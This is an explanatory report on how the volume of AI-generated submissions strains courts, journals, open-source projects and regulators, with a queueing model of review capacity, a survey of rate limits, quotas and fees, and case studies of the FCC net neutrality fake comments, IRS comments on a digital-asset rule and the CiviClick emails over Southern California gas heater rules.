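# Harm from the volume of AI output, and limits on throughput as a safety measure

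## How quantity alone can do harm

Generative AI produces text, images, music and computer code on request, at almost no cost per item. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that many institutions had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received, and that their staff cannot keep up now that writing is easy. The limit was informal. Anyone who wanted to send a letter to a legislator or a claim to a court had to write it, and most people never did. Schneier and Sanders find the same problem at newspapers, academic journals, legislatures, courts, employers and open-source software projects, and at the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which stopped taking submissions in 2023.

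They do not regard the extra writing as bad in itself. Wealthy people have always been able to hire someone to polish a letter or a job application, and researchers whose first language is not English have had to pay for editing. Cheap writing help gives everyone else the same service. Some of the extra writing therefore comes from people with every right to send it, and recipients cannot simply treat it as spam.

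The widest survey of the problem so far, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), searched 12 countries for public services where requests had grown in number or length and where an official or a reputable outside source attributed the growth to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met these criteria, and in 58 of those, officials themselves had pointed to AI. Cases chosen this way cannot show how common the problem is or how much of any surge AI caused, but they do show that it affects many kinds of service, from benefit claims to planning consultations. The strain was moderate, with overworked staff and requests for more money, but no service was near collapse.

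### Separating volume from content

Harm from volume is damage caused by the number of items that arrive. A harm is of this kind if it would remain even if every item were acceptable on its own, but would disappear if only one item were sent. A better filter for bad content will therefore not prevent it.

Vexatious litigants were harming courts through sheer quantity long before language models existed. They file claim after claim, and as Schmitz and colleagues point out, the law entitles them to file each one, although together the claims overwhelm the court. The claims lack merit, but the same number of sound claims would also overwhelm the court, since each would take at least as much of a judge's time. One claim on its own would trouble nobody. By contrast, the AI-generated medical certificates that people in Brazil have submitted to obtain disability benefits do harm through their content,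 however many there are. A single successful fake costs the public money, and there would be no fraud if every certificate were genuine.

In open-source software, AI output does harm both through its volume and through individual bad contributions. Projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, called pull requests, which a few maintainers, often volunteers, must review. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected complaints from maintainers and mentors, then examined more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 projects. In 2025 the number of pull requests rose and the share that maintainers accepted fell. Even if every request had been sound, maintainers would have had more to review, so part of the harm comes from volume. But a single bad request can also do damage. One mentor described an AI-generated "fix" for an invented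 problem, which deleted large blocks of code and broke the project. The falling acceptance rate does not show how much each cause contributed, because maintainers may reject work because it is poor or because they lack time to read it.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a 2025 study, sorted publicly reported incidents into 41 harms. The only one new to the literature was harm from volume, which the study called "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI material pollutes places meant for human work, such as magazine submissions or job portals. That label still depends on who or what wrote the material, but the two questions above apply to any author, since a court with ten thousand handwritten claims would have the same trouble.

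### Four routes from volume to harm

Volume can do harm by four routes, and one flood may take several of them at once.

Overload is the simplest way that quantity alone can do harm. Checking everything that arrives takes more than the available review capacity, meaning the hours of competent attention that a recipient can give in a period, so items wait, go unread or are read carelessly. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), if a journal receives *k* times as many manuscripts and has the same referees, each manuscript gets roughly 1/*k* of the checking time.

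Crowding out happens when the number of items makes good ones harder to find, such as one good novel among thousands of new ones. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, tracked 14,419 self-published works of genre fiction on Amazon. By early 2026, about 19 times as many titles were finding buyers each quarter as in early 2023, but their combined revenue was only about nine times as high. Both figures need care because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it starts almost empty, and because books tend to sell less as they age. A comparison of launches is firmer evidence. Revenue per title from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres, even for books in which a detector found no AI text. Books with substantial AI text made up a fifth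 of the titles but earned about a ninth of the revenue, so any market share they gained came mainly from their number.

The increase in books may not have hurt readers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, find that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that the average book was used less and rated worse. Yet more books reached a modest readership, and they estimate that consumers gained slightly. Authors who had published before kept up their output of books without AI. Crowding out can therefore reduce writers' income while slightly benefiting the public, and whether it is harmful on balance depends on whose losses one counts.

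A large volume of messages can inflate the apparent support for a view when the recipient judges how many people hold it by counting messages. Schneier and Sanders give the example of lobbyists who have an AI write many letters and pass them off as the opinions of separate citizens. Each letter might make a fair point, but the total misrepresents how many citizens hold the view. A legislator who considered only the arguments and ignored the number of letters would lose nothing but the time spent reading them.

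The remaining route, loss of the effort signal, can do harm even when readers have enough time. Effort used to show that a sender was serious, but it no longer does when a message takes almost no work to produce. An employer can learn little from a well-tailored cover letter if every applicant has one. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the change on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for one-off coding jobs. Before language models came into wide use, an application one standard deviation better fitted to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to pay this premium, because careful applicants more often finished the job. After the models spread, the premium fell sharply, and among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-fitted ones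 had taken less effort to write.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real applications still carry some information. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website over six months in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They also found that cover letters lost their value, but found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. The two results are compatible because a market can fill as many jobs as before, at similar pay, but with less able workers.

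Recipients who restrict submissions to prevent these harms also harm legitimate senders. Some open-source projects now take contributions by invitation only or refuse all unsolicited changes, and Afroz and colleagues warn that projects find their next maintainers through the channels this closes. In their data, people who contribute just once fared worst, with the acceptance rate for their pull requests falling 18.18% below the level that earlier trends predicted. That group includes both careless submitters and honest beginners. Schmitz and colleagues note that in public services, fees and compulsory appointments put off poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

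### When load exceeds capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a compact condition for avoiding overload:

volume × load per item ≤ capacity, or *V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of items that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time needed to check one item properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available in that period. Naito offers this as a hypothesis about institutions and has not fitted it to data.

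Suppose an office has 100 hours of review time a week and each item takes an hour. If 80 items arrive each week, the staff review them all and have 20 hours to spare. If 120 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year, when a new item at the back of the line waits about ten weeks. If arrivals then fall back to 80 a week, the staff need another year to clear the backlog, because they have only 20 spare hours a week.

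Staff can avoid a backlog by reading faster, giving each of the 120 items 50 minutes instead of an hour, but the harm is then harder to see. Suppose that one item in ten contains a serious error, and that reviewers catch nine errors in ten with a full hour but only eight in ten when they hurry. At 80 items a week they miss 0.8 errors. At 120 they miss 2.4, three times as many from one and a half times the volume. The errors they catch also rise, from 7.2 to 9.6 a week, so to people inside the office, review seems to be working better. Naito makes the general point that institutions observe and react to the errors they catch, while the undetected ones accumulate. Patent offices provide some evidence that hurry matters. Examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

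The same overload can occur without any increase in the number of items. If the office still receives 80 items but each now takes an hour and a half, the work again comes to 120 hours. Longer or more complex requests were the more common complaint in the cases that Schmitz and colleagues gathered. Of the 84 cases, 76 involved such requests, 50 involved a greater number of requests, and 42 involved both. German social courts have received letters of more than 4,000 pages. A cap on the number of letters would not prevent letters that long, but a page limit might.

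Nor does trouble wait until volume reaches capacity. The 80-item week assumed a steady flow, whereas real items arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. For the simplest queue of this kind, with a single reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from an item's arrival to its completion is

*T* = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items the office can handle per week and λ is the number that arrive. The formula holds only while λ is below μ. With μ = 100 it gives:

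| Arrivals per week (λ) | Spare capacity per week | Average time to completion | Average number of items in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 items | 0.05 weeks | 4 |
| 95 | 5 items | 0.2 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 1 item | 1 week | 99 |

Between the top row and the bottom, arrivals grow by about 24% and the delay grows twentyfold. This happens because reviewers can't save the idle hours of a quiet spell for when many items arrive at once. An office with 20 spare hours a week absorbs such a burst in a day or two, but an office with one spare hour is still working through it when the next one arrives. When staff are busy 95% of the time, a small further rise in volume will multiply delays, even though managers may think the office is efficient.

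Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, apply this formula to academic journals. They use it as a convenient approximation, since editorial work is never a single line with one reviewer, but their results require only that delays rise more and more steeply as load increases. An obvious remedy is to let AI do part of the checking. In their model, an AI screen catches flawed papers and saves referees some routine work, but correct, unimportant papers pass the screen and still need a human reader. If easier writing brings in enough of these papers to take up more time than the screen saves, delays grow even though checking is faster. Adding capacity may also fall short in the long run, because load that grows by a percentage eventually overtakes staff numbers that grow by a fixed amount.

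### Kinds of limit, and where they apply

Senders have little reason to limit themselves, because each one gains from sending another item and someone else has to read it. Economists call this kind of burden on others an externality. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a theoretical model of creative markets, describes the flood of AI material as a "congestion externality" and argues that governance should shift its focus from copyright and training data to managing the volume of output. This is a reason to have limits, but it doesn't settle which kind to use.

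There are five main kinds of limit on throughput. Several have recently been tried in academic publishing, and Lawford (2026) collects examples in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*.

| Kind | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions per unit of time for an account, key or channel | arXiv, a repository for research papers, has accepted two submissions per submitter per month since October 2026 |
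| Quota | Submissions per person or organisation over a longer period | *The Accounting Review* allows an author eight first-round submissions in 24 months |
| Price | Nothing directly; each item costs money | *California Management Review* introduced a submission fee in September 2026, after caps had proved insufficient |
| Delay | How soon an item can go forward | Naito proposes a waiting period, tied to the submitter's identity, for material above a cap |
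| Compute cap | Computation that a user, task or system may use | An AI company stops a task once it has used a set amount of processing |

Quotas and fees have different effects, even when they let through the same number of items. A quota forces authors to choose among their own papers. They can choose well if they rank their papers correctly, even if they misjudge how good the papers are in absolute terms, as authors at one large computer science conference did when they put their chance of acceptance at 70% and the true rate was about 25%. A quota is rigid, though, because someone with five excellent papers gets no more room than someone with none. A fee is more flexible, but it also sorts people by how much the money matters to them.

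Lawford shows how extreme that sorting can be. Suppose every author has eight papers to submit and the journal can review an average of two per author. Half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the other half, though their papers are equally good. In his model, a fee high enough to bring submissions down to capacity leads the less sensitive half to send four papers each and the others to send none. A quota of two papers per author would have kept both groups submitting. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, including a ceiling on how much any paper can be worth to its author. Still, the danger it identifies grows as AI gives each author more papers to send, because the fee must then rise to keep submissions within capacity.

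Limits also differ in where they apply. An AI provider can restrict how much a customer generates, which acts before anything reaches a recipient. But this binds only that provider's customers, and Schneier and Sanders observe that highly capable models already run on a laptop. A limit can apply to the sender's account, as on Freelancer.com, where the number of job applications a worker may send depends on the membership plan. It can apply to the channel, as when the Japanese authorities blocked submissions by internet address during a public consultation on energy policy. Or the recipient can impose it, as a journal does by charging a fee. Recipients know their own capacity best, but a limit they impose protects nobody else, and a sender whom one journal turns away can try another.

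A sender can evade a per-account limit by opening a second account. Identity binding prevents this by tying the allowance to a verified person or organisation. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build digital identity into their most exposed services, so that those services can automatically enforce a limit per claimant. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity system, though these vary widely in maturity. A service that lacks one when a surge begins will probably have to fall back on fees or closed channels, which it can introduce much faster.

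## The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet services in the US, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and asked the public to comment. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more comments than any US agency had ever received on a proposed rule. Language models could not yet write a convincing letter. People produced this volume with form letters, hired marketing firms and simple software, so the case shows what volume can do without AI.

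### What an agency owes to commenters

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and let the public respond before they adopt it. This procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which entitles "interested persons" to submit "data, views, or arguments". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, describes agencies' duties in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). An agency must consider the relevant matter in the comments and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. If somebody challenges the rule in court, the agency must show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue. Otherwise, the law professor Richard Pierce notes in a statement attached to the ACUS document, the court will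 reject the rule as arbitrary and capricious.

An agency's duty to answer comments grows with the number of issues raised, not the number of messages. One answer will do for a million copies of the same objection, but the agency must also find and answer a serious point that only one person raised. A huge docket (the public file of comments on a rule) may therefore add little to the writing that staff must do, but it can add a great deal of searching.

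Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University, said on the Regulatory Transparency Project's podcast *Deep Dive Episode 151* that proposed rules have usually drawn a few dozen comments and no more than a couple of hundred. These tend to be long, and they come from companies and advocacy groups that deal with the agency regularly. Postcard campaigns occasionally brought in tens of thousands of comments even before the internet, and the largest online campaigns now bring in millions.

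Many people think of a comment as a vote, and Pierce regards this belief as the source of the whole problem. In his view, the procedure exists to collect evidence, and a comment that only declares support or opposition has no value for the decision. The totals also cannot measure public opinion, because the people who comment are not a representative sample.

Nina Mendelson, a senior fellow of ACUS, agrees that rulemaking is not a plebiscite but disagrees with Pierce about when public opinion is relevant. Under some statutes it is irrelevant, since whether a species is endangered, for example, depends on its habitat and chances of survival and not on how much people like it. But ordinary people's views are relevant when agencies must weigh values under a statute, such as the importance of accessible bathrooms to the dignity of wheelchair users. Mendelson also cites a Coast Guard plan from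 the early 2000s to create live-fire zones for weapons practice in the Great Lakes. The Coast Guard thought the risk minimal and had not seriously sought comment. It eventually abandoned the plan, and she argues that comments would have revealed the public resistance sooner. On this view, a large number of comments is a reason to investigate further, though it can't settle the matter.

### Who sent the comments

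The FCC had almost 22 million comments when the official comment period closed, and another three million arrived afterwards, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on a study for ACUS. About 6% were unique, and senders submitted the rest more than once, in some cases hundreds of thousands of times. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. A consulting firm later traced about a third of the comments to temporary or disposable email domains.

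The unique comments, six per cent of the 22 million, numbered about 1.3 million. Reading just these at one minute each would take 22,000 hours, or a year's work for eleven people. Reading all 22 million at that pace would take more than 180 people a year.

The fullest account of where the comments came from is the New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021), which classed nearly 18 million of the 22 million as fake. Nearly all of these came from three sources:

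| Source | Fake comments | Position on repeal | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for the broadband industry | About 8.5 million | For | Real people, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old college student | More than 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| An unknown party | More than 1.6 million | Against | Invented |

The marketing firms were lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to advertisers. Broadband for America, an industry group, hired six of them, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). They were supposed to recruit willing commenters, and some offered prizes to attract them. Instead, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, they attached comments to names they had already collected, bought or copied from a data breach.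 The student used automated software to make up names.

The industry paid $4.2 million for its 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each, according to Arbel (2021), reporting for the Associated Press. Its whole campaign against net neutrality cost $8.2 million and included more than half a million letters to Congress. Comments were therefore already cheap in 2017. Much of what they did cost went toward obtaining real names and the appearance of consent, and the firms had reduced even that expense by not obtaining consent.

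The industry wanted the comments for their number. Law & Crime, a legal news site, quotes an email from the Attorney General's report in which a broadband executive, himself a former FCC chairman, discussed getting the comments to the current chairman, Ajit Pai, "so he can talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". This is a plain case of inflated support. The fake comments on the other side were no better a guide to opinion. The two sides' fakes were roughly equal in number, so they may have distorted the apparent balance of opinion less than the apparent number of people commenting, but nobody reading the totals in 2017 could have known that.

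The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm directly knew of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. The contractors paid the penalties. Three lead generators paid $4.4 million in 2021. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* attributes some 5.4 million comments to them, "all or nearly all" of them fraudulent. Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023) reports that three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. These penalties came four and six years after the comments were filed, too late to help the agency that had to process them. Investigators also found that lead generators had produced another 4.6 million fraudulent comments and messages for more than 100 other campaigns.

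### The night the comment site failed

On May 7, 2017, early in the proceeding, the comedian John Oliver devoted an episode of *Last Week Tonight* to net neutrality and urged viewers to comment, using a web address he had set up that led straight to the FCC's comment page. The site slowed so much that many people could not use it. The FCC blamed distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker directs many computers to send requests to a server until ordinary users can't get through. It called them "deliberate attempts by external actors", according to Cavanagh (2018) in Education Week.

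Fifteen months later the FCC's inspector general rejected that account. Federal Times (2018) reports that investigators matched the spikes in traffic to the broadcast and to the show's later posts on social media. They found none of the usual signs of a coordinated attack, such as identical requests or large simultaneous waves. The FBI had no intelligence of an attack either, according to the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. The inspector general concluded that the site probably went down because of a "flash crowd" of viewers following Oliver's links and heavy traffic caused by faults in the system's design. Stop the Cap (2018), a consumer advocacy site, reproduces the harsher findings that the claim of an attack was not based on substantive analysis, that it contradicted the agency's own expert on the filing system, and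 that the FCC had misrepresented the facts.

Genuine public interest can therefore do the same damage as a malicious flood, at least to a website. Each viewer wanted to comment, as the law invites everyone to do, and no single visit would have overloaded the server, but together they kept one another off the site. Measures against an attack would have made things worse, because blocking the traffic would have blocked the public.

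The failure was also avoidable, which makes it a weak argument for limiting comments. The system's design was partly at fault. A contractor also told the investigators, in testimony that Gizmodo published, that FCC managers had known the show was considering an episode on the subject and had not told the information technology staff. With warning, an agency can add servers for a busy night and remove them afterwards, but it can't do that with people who understand telecommunications law.

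### The burden on staff

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for ACUS, describes how large dockets affect agencies more broadly. In the summer and autumn of 2020, a team of seven scholars interviewed staff at the FCC, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Transportation and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, along with the officials who run the government's shared docket system. The report identifies three general difficulties: useful information becomes harder to extract, processing uses up resources, and the public may lose confidence in a rule or in the procedure. ACUS adds that poor handling can delay a rule.

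Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS, had filed comments in every FCC proceeding on net neutrality for fifteen years. He wrote that the deluge of comments often made it nearly impossible to search for ones that might contain relevant data. This crowding out hurts commenters as well as staff, because commenters need to find and rebut one another's arguments. May's is only one person's account, and he wanted ACUS to consider curbing mass comments.

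Yet the 2022 article that grew out of the researchers' report concludes that such comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". The researchers knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm, either in particular rulemakings or to the system overall. They had not chosen their interviewees as a representative sample, but these agencies had large dockets, where any serious trouble was likely to appear.

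One reason for the mild verdict is that most mass comments are copies, which agencies group using de-duplication software. Bull, then ACUS's research director and one of the seven researchers, said in the podcast discussion that the software can show whether two comments are identical or, say, 95% identical, which helps when an organiser has encouraged supporters to change a few words. Staff read one version and then only the differences in the others, so each further copy adds almost no work. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government administration, Richard Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, gave the example of an agency that used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

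ACUS accordingly recommended managing copies and not restricting them. Its main proposals on mass comments were these:

- The General Services Administration, which runs the shared docket system, should offer all agencies a common de-duplication tool.
- Agencies may invite campaign organisers to file one comment with many signatures.
- An agency may post a single example of a set of identical comments, provided it explains its policy and people can verify that it received theirs.
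- Any total that the agency publishes should still include the copies.

The last two points relate to an objection advocacy groups raised while ACUS was drafting its advice. In a letter published by Free press, a media advocacy group, they warned that agencies might treat genuine mass comments as an undue burden and display them in a way that hid how many people had written. Keeping the copies in the total addresses part of this concern, but it also keeps the incentive to send more copies, because organisers still get a large number to cite. ACUS expressly declined to say what weight, if any, an agency should give that number.

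De-duplication software compares wording, so it works only when senders copy one another. If a program writes every letter afresh, the software has little to group and staff must read each one. Bull said on the Regulatory Transparency Project podcast that at an ACUS event about two years earlier, most agencies had thought computer-generated comments were easy to recognise from their garbled sentences. He said the algorithms had since improved, and mentioned a study in which machine-written comments were indistinguishable from human ones. In its 2021 recommendations, ACUS named distinguishing computer-generated comments from human ones as a particular problem that agencies may face.

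### Whether campaigns change rules

If agencies ignored mass comment campaigns, the campaigns would take up staff time but could not change the rules. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) tested whether the EPA ignored them in *Lost in the flood*. They collected 1,049 campaigns from 22 rulemakings between 2012 and 2017, defining a campaign as a set of identical or nearly identical comments sponsored by an organisation and submitted by its members or supporters. They then compared campaigns with other comments by whether the EPA mentioned them in its published responses and whether the final rule contained the changes they requested.

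The EPA did respond to campaigns, but it cited them less often than other comments. According to a report by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which Balla co-directs, the agency answered the vast majority of the campaigns but adopted few of the changes they sought. Balla said in the podcast that the changes between a proposed and a final rule are less closely connected to campaigns than to substantive comments. His explanation is that the law requires agencies to consider relevant matter, and a short statement for or against a rule usually contains little of it. Campaign comments averaged only 223 words.

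The comments compared in these results differ in more than their number. Of 691 campaigns that the GW Regulatory Studies Center classified by sponsor, 411 came from environmental groups and 198 from agriculture, energy and other industries. If the environmental groups mostly asked for stricter rules than the EPA was willing to adopt, they would have had little success however they sent their requests. Sponsors also tend to file their own detailed comment alongside the campaign, so an agency can accept their argument without crediting the campaign. Still, campaigns would probably have done much better if the EPA had been treating comments as votes.

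A campaign can also work without persuading the agency. Balla points out that a large number of comments can attract political attention, which gives officials political cover for a decision they already favour or puts pressure on those who oppose it. It can also show an organisation's members that their subscriptions are being used. The broadband executive's email fits the purpose of providing cover, since Pai already supported repeal. A study that compares comments with the text of rules can't detect such effects. Balla regards mass campaigns as a form of participation, not an abuse. The FCC voted for repeal in 2017, but there were fake comments on both sides and the chairman had proposed the change himself, so there is no good reason to think the volume decided the result.

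### False names and large numbers

Much of the outrage over the docket was about fraud, which does a different kind of harm from volume. If all 22 million comments had come from real people writing under their own names, the site would still have failed after Oliver's broadcast, staff would still have needed software to get through the copies, and May would still have struggled to search the docket. But nobody would have found their name under an opinion they did not hold. The totals would have been more accurate, though still a poor measure of public opinion, because they would mainly have shown which side organised its supporters better.

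A single fake comment sent to the FCC under a real person's name would have wronged that person as much as the lead generators wronged each of the millions they impersonated. It might also have misled the agency if it claimed personal experience. Mendelson notes that it matters whether a comment on disability rules really comes from a wheelchair user. The harm of impersonation therefore comes from the content of each comment, and volume multiplies it.

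The student's invented names fall between these two cases, since they damaged the count only because they were both false and numerous. A single comment from a person who does not exist wrongs nobody in particular and barely affects the total, but millions of them make it meaningless. The same number of genuine comments would not have misstated how many people had written.

De-duplication reduces the work of reviewing comments, but it does not reveal who wrote them. ACUS recommends letting people report comments falsely filed in their names and ask the agency to remove or anonymise them. This helps people whom the lead generators impersonated, if they find out, but not with comments filed under invented names, because there is no real person to report them. ACUS also recommends tests such as reCAPTCHA, which check that a human is submitting the comment. These would have hindered the student's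 software, but they do not verify the submitter's identity.

Identity binding would go further, though its effect would depend on how the FCC checked identities. Checking names and addresses against public records would have stopped most invented commenters but not the lead generators, who had real people's details. To stop them as well, the FCC would have had to get confirmation from each person named, adding a step for every genuine commenter. Even a limit of one comment per verified person would not have kept the site running on the night of the broadcast, because Oliver's viewers needed only one comment each to overwhelm it.

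## AI-written comments at the IRS and in Southern California

De-duplication software helps less when a language model words the same objection differently for every sender. Since the net neutrality docket, two US regulators have received, or suspected they had received, comments of this kind. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, received tens of thousands of comments on one rule, some of them written with AI, and finished the rule without much delay. An air-quality agency in Southern California received about half as many emails about a rule that was later defeated. The emails may have contributed to the defeat, and some did not come from the people named on them.

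### The digital-asset rule

In August 2023 the IRS and its parent department, the Treasury, proposed a regulation on reporting transactions in digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The proposal drew 44,821 comments, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By comparison, of ten tax proposals that GAO picked at random from the years since 2017, nine drew 129 comments or fewer and one drew 11,050.

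Some commenters on the digital-asset rule said they had used AI. Nobody knows how many others used it without saying so, because the IRS cannot identify comments written with AI. Other commenters complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear.

IRS officials said that AI had increased both the number of comments and the work of handling them, because it writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. Interest groups used the older method of giving their members templates for a December 2023 proposal on a clean hydrogen tax credit, which drew 29,989 comments.

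The IRS has software that finds duplicate comments, as part of a package for handling lawsuits. AI made the software less useful for the digital-asset rule, but it still found some duplicates and helped sort comments by how responsive they were to the proposal. Officials recalled using it for only about five proposed regulations. They sometimes find it quicker to work by hand, because staff must upload the comments and set up accounts before they can use the software.

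The officials told GAO that the number of comments had not substantially changed their timetable for either rule, and that they had enough staff at the time. They issued the final digital-asset regulation in July and December 2024 and the hydrogen regulation in January 2025. Their account is believable, because if each comment takes five minutes to read, 44,821 comments take about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years' work for one person. A small team could manage that in the months between the proposal and the final rule, though the net neutrality docket was almost 500 times as large.

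This is still the officials' own account, and GAO gives no figures for the hours they spent or for how carefully they read. The case is therefore good evidence against a backlog but weaker evidence against careless reading. The outcome also depended on the staff the IRS had in 2023 and 2024, and a smaller team might not cope with the same number of comments.

GAO recommended that the IRS, together with the Treasury, set policies and procedures for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The IRS handbook on drafting regulations mentions neither mass mail campaigns nor AI, and the agency has no threshold for treating comments as mass comments. The Treasury agreed that a robust process for considering comments is crucial but disagreed with the recommendation, saying that its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and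 are deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO replied that the handbook gives no specific guidance on mass comments and that the IRS seldom uses its software for finding duplicates.

The evidence so far suggests that the Treasury's flexible approach worked. But experience with form letters is a poor guide to a docket in which every letter is different, and GAO is right that such dockets may become larger. A written policy could at least specify when staff should load a docket into the software and who will help them read it. Labelling comments as AI-written would save the IRS little work, because its officials hold that they must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it.

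### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales of home furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% electric sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance they sold, but would not have banned gas appliances. The district estimated that the cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 after the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, for the news site Canary Media, that the district's spokesperson called this number unusually high. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

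The emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells software and outreach for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it to generate opposition to the rules. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a utility that fought the rules. He has not said who paid for the campaign.

Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates and generated over 20,000 messages. The district, South Coast AQMD, published a list of letters that roughly supports that total. It includes a batch of 9,331 letters in opposition, received in March 2025, and another of 14,369, received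 three days before the vote. The list does not name the platform behind either batch. Klink also said that the second round of outreach had produced three times as many emails as the first, but the second batch is only about one and a half times as large.

Some of the emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the district itself had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared under different people's names. Staff then asked 172 of the named senders whether they knew about the messages. Only five replied, Takemura reports. Two confirmed that they had sent letters, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. The district said five replies were too few to draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

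If the replies were accurate, between three and 170 of the 172 people had not written, so the check does not show that three-fifths of the emails were false. People who learn that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply than people who remember writing, which would make the problem look worse than it was. Some who replied that they knew nothing may also have forgotten filling in a form. The check is still a reason to investigate, because even three false emails would have wronged the people whose names were used.

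Similar cases have occurred elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick was involved in the pipeline campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules that came through a different platform, Speak4. These reports make it less likely that the three denials in Los Angeles were all due to forgetting, but they do not show how many of the 20,000 emails were false.

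Environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. When Takemura wrote in March 2026, no formal investigation had begun. According to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), 22 state and local elected officials joined the call on March 18 and asked three more district attorneys to investigate. (An astroturf campaign is a paid campaign made to look spontaneous.) An investigator with legal powers could ask CiviClick for its records of who agreed to send what. Those records would settle far more than emailing the people named again.

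### AI's part and the effect on the vote

The Los Angeles Times broke the story in February 2026. Government Technology republished it as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, though it has not been established that AI generated the comments or that they swayed the board.

CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform. According to the technology site Futurism, it advertises a message generator and "auto-randomizing" text. Clevinger boasted in the sponsored interview that the campaign had sent personalised messages, whereas most platforms push standard form letters. But Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner for the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial.

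The district's staff examined the emails' language patterns and technical data but did not definitively conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Varied wording would not prove that AI wrote them, since an ordinary program can insert names and swap sentences in a template. Whether CiviClick composed the messages with AI or a template makes no difference to the people who say they never wrote to the district.

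The evidence that the emails influenced the board is stronger, but most of it comes from people who were guessing or had something to sell. Agency insiders, whom the Los Angeles Times did not name, thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said CiviClick's work had "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in an article meant to advertise the company. Clevinger said in the same article that they had won by one vote, but one member switching sides would have produced a tie, and the rules would have passed only if two had switched.

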